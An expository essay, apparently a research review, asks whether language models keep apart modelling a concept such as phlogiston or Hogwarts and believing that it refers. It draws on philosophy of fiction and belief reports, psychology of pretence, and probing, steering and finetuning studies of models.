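# Do language models separate modelling a concept from believing that it refers?

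## Having a concept without believing that it refers

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that everything that burns contains a fire-like substance called phlogiston, which wood gives off when it burns and iron gives off when it rusts. Chemists now hold that no such substance exists and that wood and iron take up oxygen instead. A good historian of chemistry can predict what a phlogiston theorist would infer from an experiment without believing that phlogiston exists.

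People often have a concept without believing that it refers to anything real. It is a research question whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this too. These models write competently about phlogiston, Hogwarts (the school of magic in the Harry Potter novels) and the convictions of people who disagree with one another. They might treat everything they model as real, or they might internally separate modelling something from treating it as real, as the historian does.

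A historian can reason with the concept of phlogiston as well as define it. Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes how Carl Wilhelm Scheele in 1774 mixed a mineral he called manganese with muriatic acid (hydrochloric acid) and obtained chlorine, a poisonous yellow-green gas. Scheele called the gas "dephlogisticated muriatic acid" because he thought the manganese had removed phlogiston from the acid. He also reported that manganese dissolved better in acids when he added sugar or honey, which he considered rich in phlogiston. A historian can see how the two observations fit together for Scheele, who thought that manganese takes up phlogiston and that sugar supplies it. She can also guess which other additives he would have expected to work. She can do both without believing that sugar contains phlogiston.

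The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that historians could understand an older theory even if it and its successor had no common language into which both could be fully translated. By translation he meant mechanically substituting one string of words for another, and he argued that no expression of modern chemistry could simply replace "phlogiston" in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains that, for Kuhn, historians understand old statements by setting aside current conceptions that would distort their reading. On this account, the historian can grasp Scheele's concept by setting aside modern chemistry while she reads him, and return to it afterwards.

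### Content, attitude and reference

Philosophers describe the historian's position by distinguishing content from attitude. *Content* is what a thought or sentence expresses, whether or not anyone believes it, and an *attitude* is the way someone holds that content. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan believed that a heated metal gives off phlogiston, until he abandoned the theory. The historian can think the same thing without believing it. Fiora Salis (2014) describes the underlying assumption that imagination can have the same contents as belief, desire or perception, and differs from them in some other way.

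The other distinction is between meaning and reference. A *referring term* is a word or name that picks out something that exists. "Oxygen" refers, but "phlogiston" and "Hogwarts" do not, although they have meaning because speakers know how to use them and what would follow if they applied to anything. Some cases are less clear. "Dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for a gas he had prepared, picked out oxygen, although the name rests on a mistaken theory. Henry Cavendish at one time took inflammable air (hydrogen) to be pure phlogiston, so "phlogiston" arguably referred when he used it. The usual verdict that "phlogiston" does not refer is about the substance the theory needed, and no such substance exists. Someone makes an *existence commitment* when they take a concept to apply to something that exists. Kirwan made one about phlogiston, but the historian does not.

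Content can have at least four statuses. Kirwan *believed* that metals lose phlogiston. The same content would be *fictional* in a novel whose heroine bottles and sells phlogiston. In its discussion of imagination, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Neil Van Leeuwen with an influential account of the attitude suited to fiction, in which a person regards something as fictional rather than believing it true. A chemistry teacher may *suppose* for the sake of argument that metals lose phlogiston. A historian *attributes* the idea to Kirwan. Philosophers call this a de dicto report, which conveys what someone accepts without committing the reporter to the existence of what it mentions.

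Supposing and attributing look alike, because the teacher and the historian both reason from a claim they reject, but they combine it with different background assumptions. The teacher supposes that phlogiston leaves a metal when it burns to a powder, then draws on her own chemistry. She adds the measured gain in weight and asks the class how a thing can grow heavier by losing a part. The historian has to reason with Kirwan's or Cavendish's chemistry and keep her own out, so she would be wrong to conclude from the weight gain that Kirwan must have given up on the spot. Chang, agreeing here with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, points out that phlogiston theorists could accept that something from the air enters the metal and still hold that phlogiston leaves it. In Cavendish's version, adding dephlogisticated air to a body is equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water.

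### What a language model does with text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. During *pretraining*, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its *weights*, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the aim of this stage as density estimation, which means approximating the probability distribution of the training text. This aim favours true sentences only to the extent that they are likely under that distribution.

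That text mixes fact, fiction and error. About a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction, according to a count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* that Roland and So (2026) cite in *Generative AI & Fictionality*. Novels are full of proper names that seem to refer to particular people but do not. *HALoGEN* (2025) illustrates error with the example of a training corpus that contains both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that put his birth in Kenya.

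A model can predict text very well without sorting fiction from fact. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) includes an unfinished test sentence in which Harry climbs the headmaster's tower, looking forward to telling "Professor" something. The original model assigned 72% probability to "D", as in Dumbledore, and 28% to "McG", as in McGonagall. Anyone who knows the books would guess the same, and the guess requires no view about whether Dumbledore exists. There is also reason to expect some sorting, because a model that registers what kind of document it is continuing, and what kind of thing the document is about, will predict better than one that does not. For example, newspapers do not report on exam results at Hogwarts, and encyclopedias call the place fictional.

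A language model processes text in *layers*. Each layer transforms the numbers, called *activations*, that it receives from the layer before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a progression towards more abstract representations. Most of the evidence on whether models separate having a concept from believing that it refers comes from reading these activations, altering them, or changing the weights that produce them.

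A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A probe for truth learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* from labelled examples, and classifies a statement as true when *w·h + b* is above zero, where *h* is the list of activations at one layer. If true and false statements separate along *w*, researchers call *w* a *truth direction*. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on ordinary factual statements, then applied them to statements that some person, company or object exists. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

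*Steering* addresses that gap. Researchers change *h* to *h + αd*, where *d* is a vector and *α* is a chosen strength, and see how the output changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a direction in Google's Gemma 2 models that is active on names the model cannot recall facts about. The model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player when they added this direction, and made up facts about a nonexistent player when they instead added a direction tied to familiar names.

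*Finetuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text. It changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts, whereas the effect of steering ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. In *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), the text consists of generated documents, such as news articles or reports, that treat a chosen claim as true.

### Three tests of separation

People disagree about whether models have beliefs at all, so we define the property in a way that doesn't depend on the answer. We call it *separation* and judge it by three tests.

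*Status difference* requires that the model's internal state differ according to whether it treats content as real, fictional, supposed or merely attributed to someone. *Shared content* requires that the model use the same representation of a concept whether or not it takes the concept to refer. The historian meets this requirement because she denies the existence of the same substance that Scheele believed in. Otherwise, her denial would not contradict his belief. *Contained use* requires that content the model treats as fictional, supposed or merely attributed stay out of what it asserts or infers about the real world. If a fire brigade asks the historian how to store sugar, she does not mention phlogiston.

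A system could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a probe can detect "fictional" in a model's activations whenever Hogwarts comes up, and the model uses the same information about the school in every context. If the model still lists Hogwarts among real schools when asked for boarding schools in Scotland, it passes the tests for a status difference and shared content but fails the test for contained use.

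A developer could add a filter that deletes a list of fictional names from a system's factual answers. Hogwarts would then never appear among the boarding schools, so by this evidence its use would be contained, even if the model itself didn't distinguish Hogwarts from Eton. The filter would miss any fictional school that wasn't on the list.

Shared content can also be the only thing missing. Imagine a model with one store of information for telling stories and another for answering questions about what exists, where the second holds nothing about Hogwarts except that there is no such place. This model could describe the school's moving staircases in a story and deny, when asked, that the school exists. But it could not work out whether the staircases would pass a safety inspection if the school did exist, because the store it uses for questions about what exists has no information about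 them.

Separation can also be partial, and training can damage it. Nutter and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether various entities were real. It gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. They then applied SDF with unrelated documents, about the habits of an AI assistant at an invented firm called Nexus Research, and the figure for Harry Potter rose to 55%. The internal difference between real and fictional entities shrank too. A probe fitted to the original model distinguished them with a score of 84, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but scored only 65 on the retrained models. Some of that fall may be because a probe fitted to one model works less well on another. Since 65 is still above chance, the retrained models seem to have kept some of the internal difference, even though they rated Harry Potter as more likely real than not.

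### Familiarity is not existence

A model has far more text about Hogwarts to learn from than about most real villages. *Harry Potter and the Action Prediction Challenge from Natural Language* (2019) counted 432 uses of spells in the novels and collected 82,836 from fan fiction on a single website. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can also generate a near-exact copy of the entire first novel from a short snippet of its opening, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

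Most real places are mentioned rarely. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind the OLMo models. A few names occur constantly and most occur rarely. They also had the models judge which of two entities was more popular. The rankings from the larger model's judgments had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the counts. So a model can estimate fairly well how often a name occurred in its training data. If it used that estimate to decide what exists, it would wrongly conclude that Hogwarts is real and that many real villages are not.

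This makes some internal findings easy to misread. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right. Hogwarts would meet that standard as easily as Paris, so the directions they found show whether the model recognises an entity, not whether it believes the entity exists. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares activations for real names, such as Tesla and Curie, with activations for names that it labels fictional, such as Vogelkirche. The real names bring up associations like "alternating" and "radioactive", while the others bring up only fragments of the names themselves. But Vogelkirche does not come from any well-known fiction, so the contrast may well be between familiar and unfamiliar names, and Dumbledore would have been a better test. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about non-existent things, uses concepts that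 do not occur in a training corpus. This is a sensible way to catch a model making things up about empty names, but it excludes well-known fictional things such as Hogwarts.

A cleaner design varies the two properties separately. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses both familiar fictional statements, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and statements about places with invented names. Measured by the probabilities that 21 models gave to their words, the fictional statements were on average more familiar than those with invented names, and false statements about real things were more familiar than either.

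Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested this most directly in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?", began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They did this for 24 famous fictional entities, each paired with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The fictional entities averaged a 0.002 probability of being real, and the real ones averaged 0.994. Another 24 pairs matched invented names with real things, some of them obscure, such as the non-existent town of Harrowdeen with Ravenglass, a small place on the English coast. The invented names averaged 0.008 and the real ones 0.946. A model that judged by familiarity would have rated Hogwarts more likely to be real than Ravenglass. These are group averages, with no separate score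 for either place, but gaps this large make it unlikely that familiarity was the deciding factor.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the questions are worded. Nutter and colleagues, who devised the method, tried fifteen phrasings and kept the seven on which unmodified models separated real entities from the rest by a wide margin. "Is it real or fictional?" separated them by almost 90 percentage points on Qwen3-14B. An unfinished sentence beginning "In truth", which the model had to complete with "real" or "not real", did not separate them at all. The researchers also let the model continue its answers freely and had another model judge them. Among the answers that the judge could classify, Qwen3-14B affirmed the existence of 99.7% of the real entities and 0.9% of the famous fictional ones, so the gap does not come from forcing a choice between two words. But this test used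 the same selected questions, all of which ask about existence outright. A model could answer them because "Hogwarts" and "fictional" often appear together in its training text, as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" do. Its answers when nobody has raised the subject of existence, as with the list of boarding schools, are a harder test.

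## Philosophical accounts of fiction and of belief reports

"Sherlock Holmes is a detective" sounds true and "Sherlock Holmes is a ballet dancer" sounds false, although Holmes never existed. One explanation is that speakers mean "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes is a detective" but leave out the prefix. The full sentence can be true without Holmes existing. David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) develops this idea into an account of what the prefix "in the fiction *f*" means.

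The prefix explains why it is risky to combine facts from a story with facts about the world. In the stories, Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Lewis had heard that the only building ever at that address was a bank. It does not follow that Holmes lived in a bank, because the statement about Holmes has a tacit prefix and the statement about the building does not. A system that lost track of the prefix might wrongly report that a detective had lived in a real bank.

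### What is true in a story

Stories leave most things unsaid. Badura and Berto point out in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* that Emily Brontë does not describe Heathcliff's clothes at his last meeting with Catherine, but readers know he isn't dressed as a circus clown. To explain how readers know such things, Lewis used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In some possible worlds, someone tells the Holmes stories word for word as known fact, which Conan Doyle only pretended to do in our world.

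The simplest proposal, Analysis 0, is that something is true in a story if it is true in every world where someone tells the story as known fact. This makes too few things true in the story. Conan Doyle never states how many nostrils Holmes has, so in some of those worlds Holmes has three, and Analysis 0 does not make it true that he has two. Lewis therefore offered two standards for comparing the worlds with one another.

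Under *Analysis 1*, "In the fiction *f*, A" is true if and only if, among the worlds where someone tells *f* as known fact, some world where A is true differs less from our world, on balance, than any world where A is not true.

*Analysis 2:* "In the fiction *f*, A" is true if and only if, for every world *w* that fits the shared beliefs of the community in which *f* originated, some world where someone tells *f* as known fact and A is true differs less from *w*, on balance, than does any world where someone tells *f* as known fact and A is not true.

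The shared beliefs in Analysis 2 are those that almost everyone in the community holds, that almost everyone believes almost everyone holds, and so on. As an exception, both analyses make everything trivially true in a story that nobody could tell as known fact in any possible world.

Conan Doyle never says in the stories whether Holmes lives closer to Paddington Station or to Waterloo Station. Among the worlds where someone tells the stories as known fact, some have London's real layout, with Paddington closer, and others have Waterloo at the end of Baker Street. Moving a station adds a difference from our world that the text doesn't require, so some world with the real layout differs less from ours than any world where Waterloo is closer. By Analysis 1, it is therefore true in the stories that Holmes lives closer to Paddington. Analysis 2 gives the same answer, because Conan Doyle's readers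 commonly knew where the stations were.

The analyses disagree when readers' beliefs differ from the facts. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a deadly snake reached its victim by a bell rope. The zoologist Carl Gans identified the snake as a Russell's viper, a species that cannot climb ropes. The text never quite confirms that Holmes is right, so under Analysis 1 the closest worlds are ones where these vipers still cannot climb ropes, the snake got in some other way and Holmes blundered. Few Victorian readers knew this about vipers, so some worlds that fit their shared beliefs contain vipers that climb ropes. Holmes is right in the story-worlds closest to those, so under Analysis 2 it is not true in the story that he blundered.

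That seems the better result, and Badura and Berto give another case that favours Analysis 2. Analysis 1 makes it true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 presidential election, because worlds where he wins are more like ours. Victorian readers had no beliefs about that election, so Analysis 2 leaves the matter open. But Analysis 2 also has a problem. Suppose an opponent of the Nazis writes a novel with a Jewish hero in Nazi Germany. If the prejudices of the time count as shared beliefs, Analysis 2 makes it true in the novel that the hero is an inferior human being, which is the opposite of what its author thought.

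A system that handled fiction as Lewis describes would need to use its ordinary knowledge of London when it reasons about Holmes. Its story facts and its ordinary knowledge would have to share content, so an isolated store of story facts would not be enough. The system would also need to replace some of that knowledge with what the original readers believed, which combines supposing with attributing. It would also have to leave some questions unanswered. There is no answer to whether Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, has an even number of hairs on his feet, and a system that confidently gave one would have misunderstood the novel.

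Contradictions within a fiction are harder to handle. Watson's only war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. No possible world matches both stories, so strictly speaking every claim would be true in the Holmes stories taken together. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested dividing an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and counting a claim as true if it is true in at least one of them. It is then true that the wound is in Watson's shoulder and true that it is in his leg, but not true that it is in both.

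This works for an author's oversight but not for Graham Priest's short story *Sylvan's Box*, whose narrator finds a box that is empty and also has a figurine in it. The contradiction is the point of the story, and no consistent fragment contains it. Badura and Berto respond by adding *impossible* worlds to Lewis's possible ones. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but readers can follow Priest's story without concluding that everything is true in it, and a system that reasons about stories needs to do the same.

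### Fiction as a guide to imagining

Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) starts from children's games. Suppose some children agree that the tree stumps in a wood are bears. If a thicket contains a stump that none of them has noticed, then in the game a bear is hiding there, even though nobody has imagined it yet. Walton calls the stump a *prop*. Under the agreement, players who come across a stump are to imagine a bear. He regards novels, paintings and films as props too. On his account, a proposition is fictional in a work if the work, together with the conventions for using it, prescribes that people imagine the proposition. A reader who imagines Holmes as a Martian gets the stories wrong, even if she enjoys imagining him that way.

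Walton discussed a "reality principle" and a "mutual belief principle", which are much like Lewis's two analyses. He doubted that either principle, or any other single rule, covers everything that readers properly infer from a work.

A work of fiction can prescribe imagining something that is true. *War and Peace* prescribes imagining that Napoleon invaded Russia, and he did. A system that labelled the contents of novels "false" would make mistakes about Napoleon. The difference in status between fiction and fact therefore cannot be the difference between false and true.

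Walton's work persuaded Lewis that the storyteller's pretence is part of a larger game in which the audience pretends to learn. Players can combine sources as historians do, so if a tale about a dragon called Scrulch never mentions fire, readers may still infer that he breathes it, because dragons do in other stories. But Lewis could not analyse pretence within pretence. In an Australian song, the singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave who boasts outrageously about his skills. The singer pretends to be a man who is pretending to tell the truth. If there were only one layer of pretence, the song would be about a man who really is the best at everything, and the joke would be lost. A system that performs the song has to distinguish the two layers, so a single label for "fictional" would not be enough.

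Readers do learn about the world from novels. *Fiction as a defeater* (Stokke 2025) argues that a work's being fiction undermines a reader's justification for believing something because the work states it, and that such a belief is knowledge only if something else defeats the doubt this raises. Lewis thought a novel can also help by drawing readers' attention to a proposition they already have plenty of evidence for but have never put into words. He warned that it can spread error in the same way when their evidence is misleading. Contained use should therefore allow a reader of *War and Peace* to learn about Napoleon, as long as she has a reason for her belief beyond the novel's saying so.

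### Whether "Holmes" refers after all

Saul Kripke denied that any possible person is Sherlock Holmes. Many possible detectives could match the stories in every detail, and nothing would make one of them, rather than another, the man Conan Doyle wrote about. Kripke said something similar about unicorns, and Lewis wrote to Walton that he needed to answer him (University of Manchester, *Letter of the Month October 2018*, 2018). Kripke also observed that the stories would still be fiction if some real Victorian had done everything in them. Lewis's requirement that someone tell the story as *known* fact deals with this objection, since Conan Doyle would have known nothing about the man. Some philosophers still defend the claim that fictional characters are possible individuals, including Haraldsen (2017) in *The Truth about Sherlock Holmes*.

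Kripke thought that fictional characters exist in our world. In his 1973 lectures, published in 2013 as *Reference and Existence*, he described them as abstract objects that come into being when people write and tell stories. In *Creatures of Fiction* (1977), Peter van Inwagen argued for a similar conclusion from literary criticism. A critic may say that some characters in nineteenth-century novels have more physical detail than any character in an eighteenth-century novel. That seems true, and it implies that there are characters. Van Inwagen distinguished the properties a character has, such as appearing in a novel, from those that a novel *ascribes* to it, such as being a detective.

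In *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999), Amie Thomasson compares fictional characters to other things people make, such as laws and works of music. On her account, Holmes began to exist when Conan Doyle wrote about him, and would cease to exist if every copy and memory of the stories disappeared.

If any of these three philosophers is right, "Holmes" refers, at least when critics discuss the character, and "Hogwarts" presumably does too. But "Hogwarts" would then refer to an abstract object, not to a school with staircases and pupils. Someone can accept that this object exists without being committed to the existence of a school of magic.

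This affects how to question a language model. Philosophers dispute the answer to "Does Hogwarts exist?", and a model trained on enough metaphysics could reasonably answer yes. Sutradhar and Roger's question, "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?", avoids this problem because the school is fictional on all of these views. A system that handles fiction well should also distinguish statements that are true only within the stories, such as "Holmes plays the violin", from statements that are true only outside them, such as "Conan Doyle created Holmes".

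### De dicto and de re

Belief reports raise the same problem about existence. W. V. Quine opens *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) by observing that "Ctesias is hunting unicorns" does not mean that there are unicorns which Ctesias is hunting. He then turns to a man called Ralph. The sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" has two readings, where "∃x" means "there is at least one x such that":

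- *De dicto:* Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy).
- *De re:* ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy).

The de dicto reading is only that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most people do, while the de re reading is that he suspects somebody in particular. Quine called these senses "notional" and "relational".

The de re reading leads to a puzzle. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he believes that this man is a spy. He has also once seen a grey-haired pillar of the community at the beach, and he believes that this man is not a spy. Ralph does not know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how one describes Ortcutt, whereas whether Ortcutt is tall does not. Quine called such contexts *referentially opaque*, because replacing one description of a man with another description of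 the same man can make a true sentence false.

His solution was to distinguish two belief relations. In a de dicto report, belief relates Ralph to a complete proposition, such as that the man in the brown hat is a spy. In a de re report, belief relates Ralph to a man and a property. Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt, and he also believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt. Both of these de re reports are true however one describes Ortcutt. They do not imply that Ralph contradicts himself, because he never attributes both properties to one man in a single thought.

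Both kinds of report are useful to a historian of chemistry. She can say, de re, that Priestley believed of oxygen that it was air without phlogiston. This commits her to the existence of oxygen but does not imply that Priestley had the modern concept. Her report of Kirwan's belief that heated metals lose phlogiston must be de dicto, because there is no phlogiston for the belief to be about.

A system that handles belief reports well therefore has to keep the believer's descriptions separate from its own. If it replaced "the man in the brown hat" with "Ortcutt", it would wrongly predict that Ralph will report Ortcutt to the police by name. Researchers test for this ability with stories about characters who hold false beliefs.

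### Two people and one witch

Peter Geach's *Intentional Identity* (1967) describes a case that the two readings do not cover. Hob thinks a witch has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether she, the same witch, killed Cob's sow. This can be true even though there are no witches. For example, both men might believe a local newspaper report that a witch is at large but have nobody in particular in mind, and Nob might never have heard of Bob's mare.

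The obvious ways of writing the report in logic differ in *scope*, the part of a formula that "there is" governs, and none of them is correct.

- *∃x (x is a witch, and Hob thinks that x blighted Bob's mare, and Nob wonders whether x killed Cob's sow).* This requires a real witch. If we leave out "x is a witch" and say only that Hob thinks x is one, it still requires a real person whom both men suspect.
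- *Hob thinks that ∃x (x is a witch and x blighted Bob's mare), and Nob wonders whether x killed Cob's sow.* This needs no witch, but the last "x" lies outside the scope of "∃x", so it stands for nothing. It is like a "she" with nobody for the word to pick up.
- *Hob thinks that ∃x (x is a witch and x blighted Bob's mare), and Nob wonders whether ∃x (x is a witch and x killed Cob's sow).* Here every "x" has a job, but the men might be thinking of two different witches.

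We cannot repair the last version by having Nob wonder whether *the witch who blighted Bob's mare* killed Cob's sow, because Nob has no thoughts about Bob's mare. Putting the whole report inside Hob's belief also fails, since Hob may not know what Nob is wondering.

Philosophers who accept abstract characters can solve this problem. Nathan Salmon proposed in *Mythical Objects* (2002) that mistaken theories and rumours can create abstract objects, as novels do. Both men's thoughts would then be about the same mythical witch, although she isn't a witch and has never harmed a sow. Another approach is to explain the sameness by the thoughts' shared origin in the newspaper's report. This needs no mythical object, but its defenders must still explain which histories make two thoughts count as being about the same witch.

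The puzzle matters for shared content because it also arises in disagreement and shared error. Scheele thought that manganese takes up phlogiston, and Kirwan thought that heated metals give *it* off. To follow their discussion, a reader has to connect both beliefs to a single concept of phlogiston without concluding from this that phlogiston exists. A system that kept a separate concept for each believer could report the two beliefs accurately, but it would miss that Scheele and Kirwan were talking about the same supposed substance.

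### How pretence stays separate in the mind

Psychologists who study pretend play ask how a mind manages this separation from moment to moment. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, begins with a child of about two who treats a banana as a telephone. Children this young are still learning what telephones are. If pretending that a banana is a telephone linked the concept *telephone* to bananas in the same way as to real telephones, the concept would soon cover bananas too. The child could then no longer pretend that a banana is a telephone, because she would believe it was one. Leslie calls this problem *representational abuse*.

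His solution is *decoupling*. The child's mind copies an ordinary representation, such as "this cup is empty", and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, which suspend its usual connections to truth, reference and existence. The original stays in place, so the child still knows that the cup is empty. Her mind can then alter the copy to produce *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*.

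General knowledge still applies inside the marks. The child knows that a full cup spills when overturned, so if she turns the cup over, she infers that the table is wet. Leslie's rule is that anything inferred from marked content must also be marked, so the table is wet only in the game and she has no need to wipe it.

Leslie based his description of pretence on belief reports because he saw the same logical features in both. A child can pretend that one object is another, that a doll's clean face is dirty, or that there is a spoon where there is none. Similarly, replacing a name in a belief report with another name for the same thing can make the report false, and a report can be true even if the belief is false or the things it mentions do not exist. He concluded that pretending is an early use of the ability to think about mental states.

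Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, keep the separation but explain it without a concept of pretending. They describe the mind as a set of "boxes", each a group of mental states that play the same causal role. A box need not correspond to a place in the brain. Beliefs go in one box and desires in another. They add a *possible world box*, whose contents represent how things would be under an assumption that the person may neither believe nor want to be true.

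An episode of pretence starts when a premise such as "this is a telephone" enters the possible world box. The pretender's beliefs become available there too, except those that conflict with the premise. The same mechanism that revises beliefs when people learn something new removes the conflicts. For example, when Nichols hears giggling and a teddy bear hitting the floor in his daughter's room, he stops believing that she is asleep. Nobody knows in detail how people revise their beliefs so quickly, and Nichols and Stich do not claim to know. Ordinary inference then fills in the rest of the scene, using the same representational code as belief. Their proposal resembles Lewis's Analysis 1, except that the pretender's beliefs take the place of the actual world.

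Nichols and Stich also watched ten college students act out scenes. In one scene, a waiter brought a diner a Japanese sword to cut his lamb chops and then accidentally beheaded the diner's companion. Inference alone could not have produced that, so they add a further mechanism for embellishment. The participants all said afterwards that it had never seemed that they were really in a restaurant. A student who pretended to hear a burglar touched the numbers 9-1-1 on a telephone without pressing them. The study was small and informal and relied partly on self-reports, but it illustrates how someone can act on a pretence while keeping track of the facts.

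The two theories make the following predictions about separation:

| Test | Leslie | Nichols and Stich |
|---|---|---|
| Status difference | Pretend content carries a mark that beliefs lack, along with a representation of who is pretending. | Pretend content has a different causal role from belief, but need not carry a label. |
| Shared content | The mind copies its ordinary representations and uses the same code. | Pretence and belief use the same code, and most of the pretender's beliefs are available in the pretence. |
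| Contained use | Conclusions from marked content keep the mark. | Conclusions stay in the possible world box. The pretender comes to believe only conditionals, such as "if this were a telephone, I could call Daddy with it", and facts about what she pretended. |

Both theories allow pretence to have effects outside itself. Nichols and Stich report that a four-year-old, Abe, refused to pretend that a monster was coming because it was "too scary", and they cite experiments in which imagined events changed people's heart rates. Contained use concerns what someone asserts or infers about the real world, so Abe's fear would not count against it, but it would count against it if he had checked under the bed for the monster.

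The theories disagree about whether a child needs a concept of pretending in order to pretend. Nichols and Stich argue that she doesn't, just as she can want a drink without a concept of wanting. On their account, a child whose mother talks into a banana can recognise the pretence just by seeing that the behaviour would make sense with a real telephone. Friedman and Leslie (2007) objected that this would count too many things as pretence. Someone who mistakes fluff for a spider and jumps is doing what would make sense if it were a spider, but he isn't pretending. Stich and Tarzia (2015) found the objection persuasive and revised the theory in *The pretense debate*, though their version still does not require children to understand mental states.

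The dispute affects what researchers should look for in a language model. If a model worked as Leslie describes, it would represent who is pretending or believing, and a probe might find similar labels on stories and on reports of people's beliefs. If it worked as Nichols and Stich describe, there might be no such label to find, and the content's status would show only in how the model used it. Both theories assume that a mind can represent a claim without first accepting it, which some psychologists dispute.

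A model could also separate fiction from fact without a mark or a box, by storing "In the stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street" as an ordinary belief, with Lewis's prefix as part of the content. That belief would be true, so a probe for truth might classify "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as true even if the model had never believed that Holmes was real.

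## What would count as a language model believing something

A child who pretends that an empty cup holds tea still believes that the cup is empty. Asking whether a language model separates fiction from fact in a similar way assumes that the model can believe things and that its words, such as "cup", are about something. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

### Whether a model's words refer

Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, texts the same sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' pattern or Luke's text.

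A model trained only on text has never met Peano or tasted an apple, but that alone does not make its output like the ants' pattern, because people also refer to things they have never encountered. Luke has never met Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that he has read just one sentence about him, the false one he repeats. His only substantive belief about Peano is really true of Gödel, yet his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. They explain this with externalism, a view they take from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which holds that a word's reference depends largely on its history. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because other speakers use it for them.

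The text a model learns from has the same sort of history. If the model counts as a member of the community that produced the text, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, regardless of what experience the model lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like members than ants do, but they do not claim to have proved that models are members.

The best objection is that membership requires an intention that models lack. A parrot that picks up "Peano" from Luke makes a sound with the same history as his, but few people would say that the parrot had referred to a mathematician, because it doesn't intend to use the name as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam himself required speakers to have such intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, that models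 cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that deferring to other speakers cannot replace them.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an implicit intention to follow the community's usage. They leave open whether models can have such an intention, and warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages through a screen. His messages seem to refer to the outside world, which suggests that isolation does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a person, and he clearly has intentions when he writes "Get me out of here!", so his case does not help with a system whose intentions are in doubt.

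Whether a model's words refer matters less for separation than it may seem. The name "Eton" traces back to a school and "Hogwarts" to a novel, whether or not a model treats them differently. A child who believes in Hogwarts doesn't make the name refer to a real school. So a model whose words refer might still fail to distinguish the real from the fictional. If its words don't refer, researchers can still measure how differently it handles the two names, though it would be harder to say what its representations are about.

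### Whether predicting text leaves room for belief

In 2022 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued that a bare language model has no beliefs in the fullest sense because it only models which words are likely to follow which. He compared it to an encyclopedia, since someone who says that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech. Herrmann and Levinstein reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. Predicting text could likewise lead a model to track the truth.

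Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a different problem, which arises even if a model represents the world accurately. A belief is mistaken if it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake. Someone can imagine being the head chef at a French restaurant without being wrong, even if she isn't one. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that models with only pretraining do not generally have beliefs.

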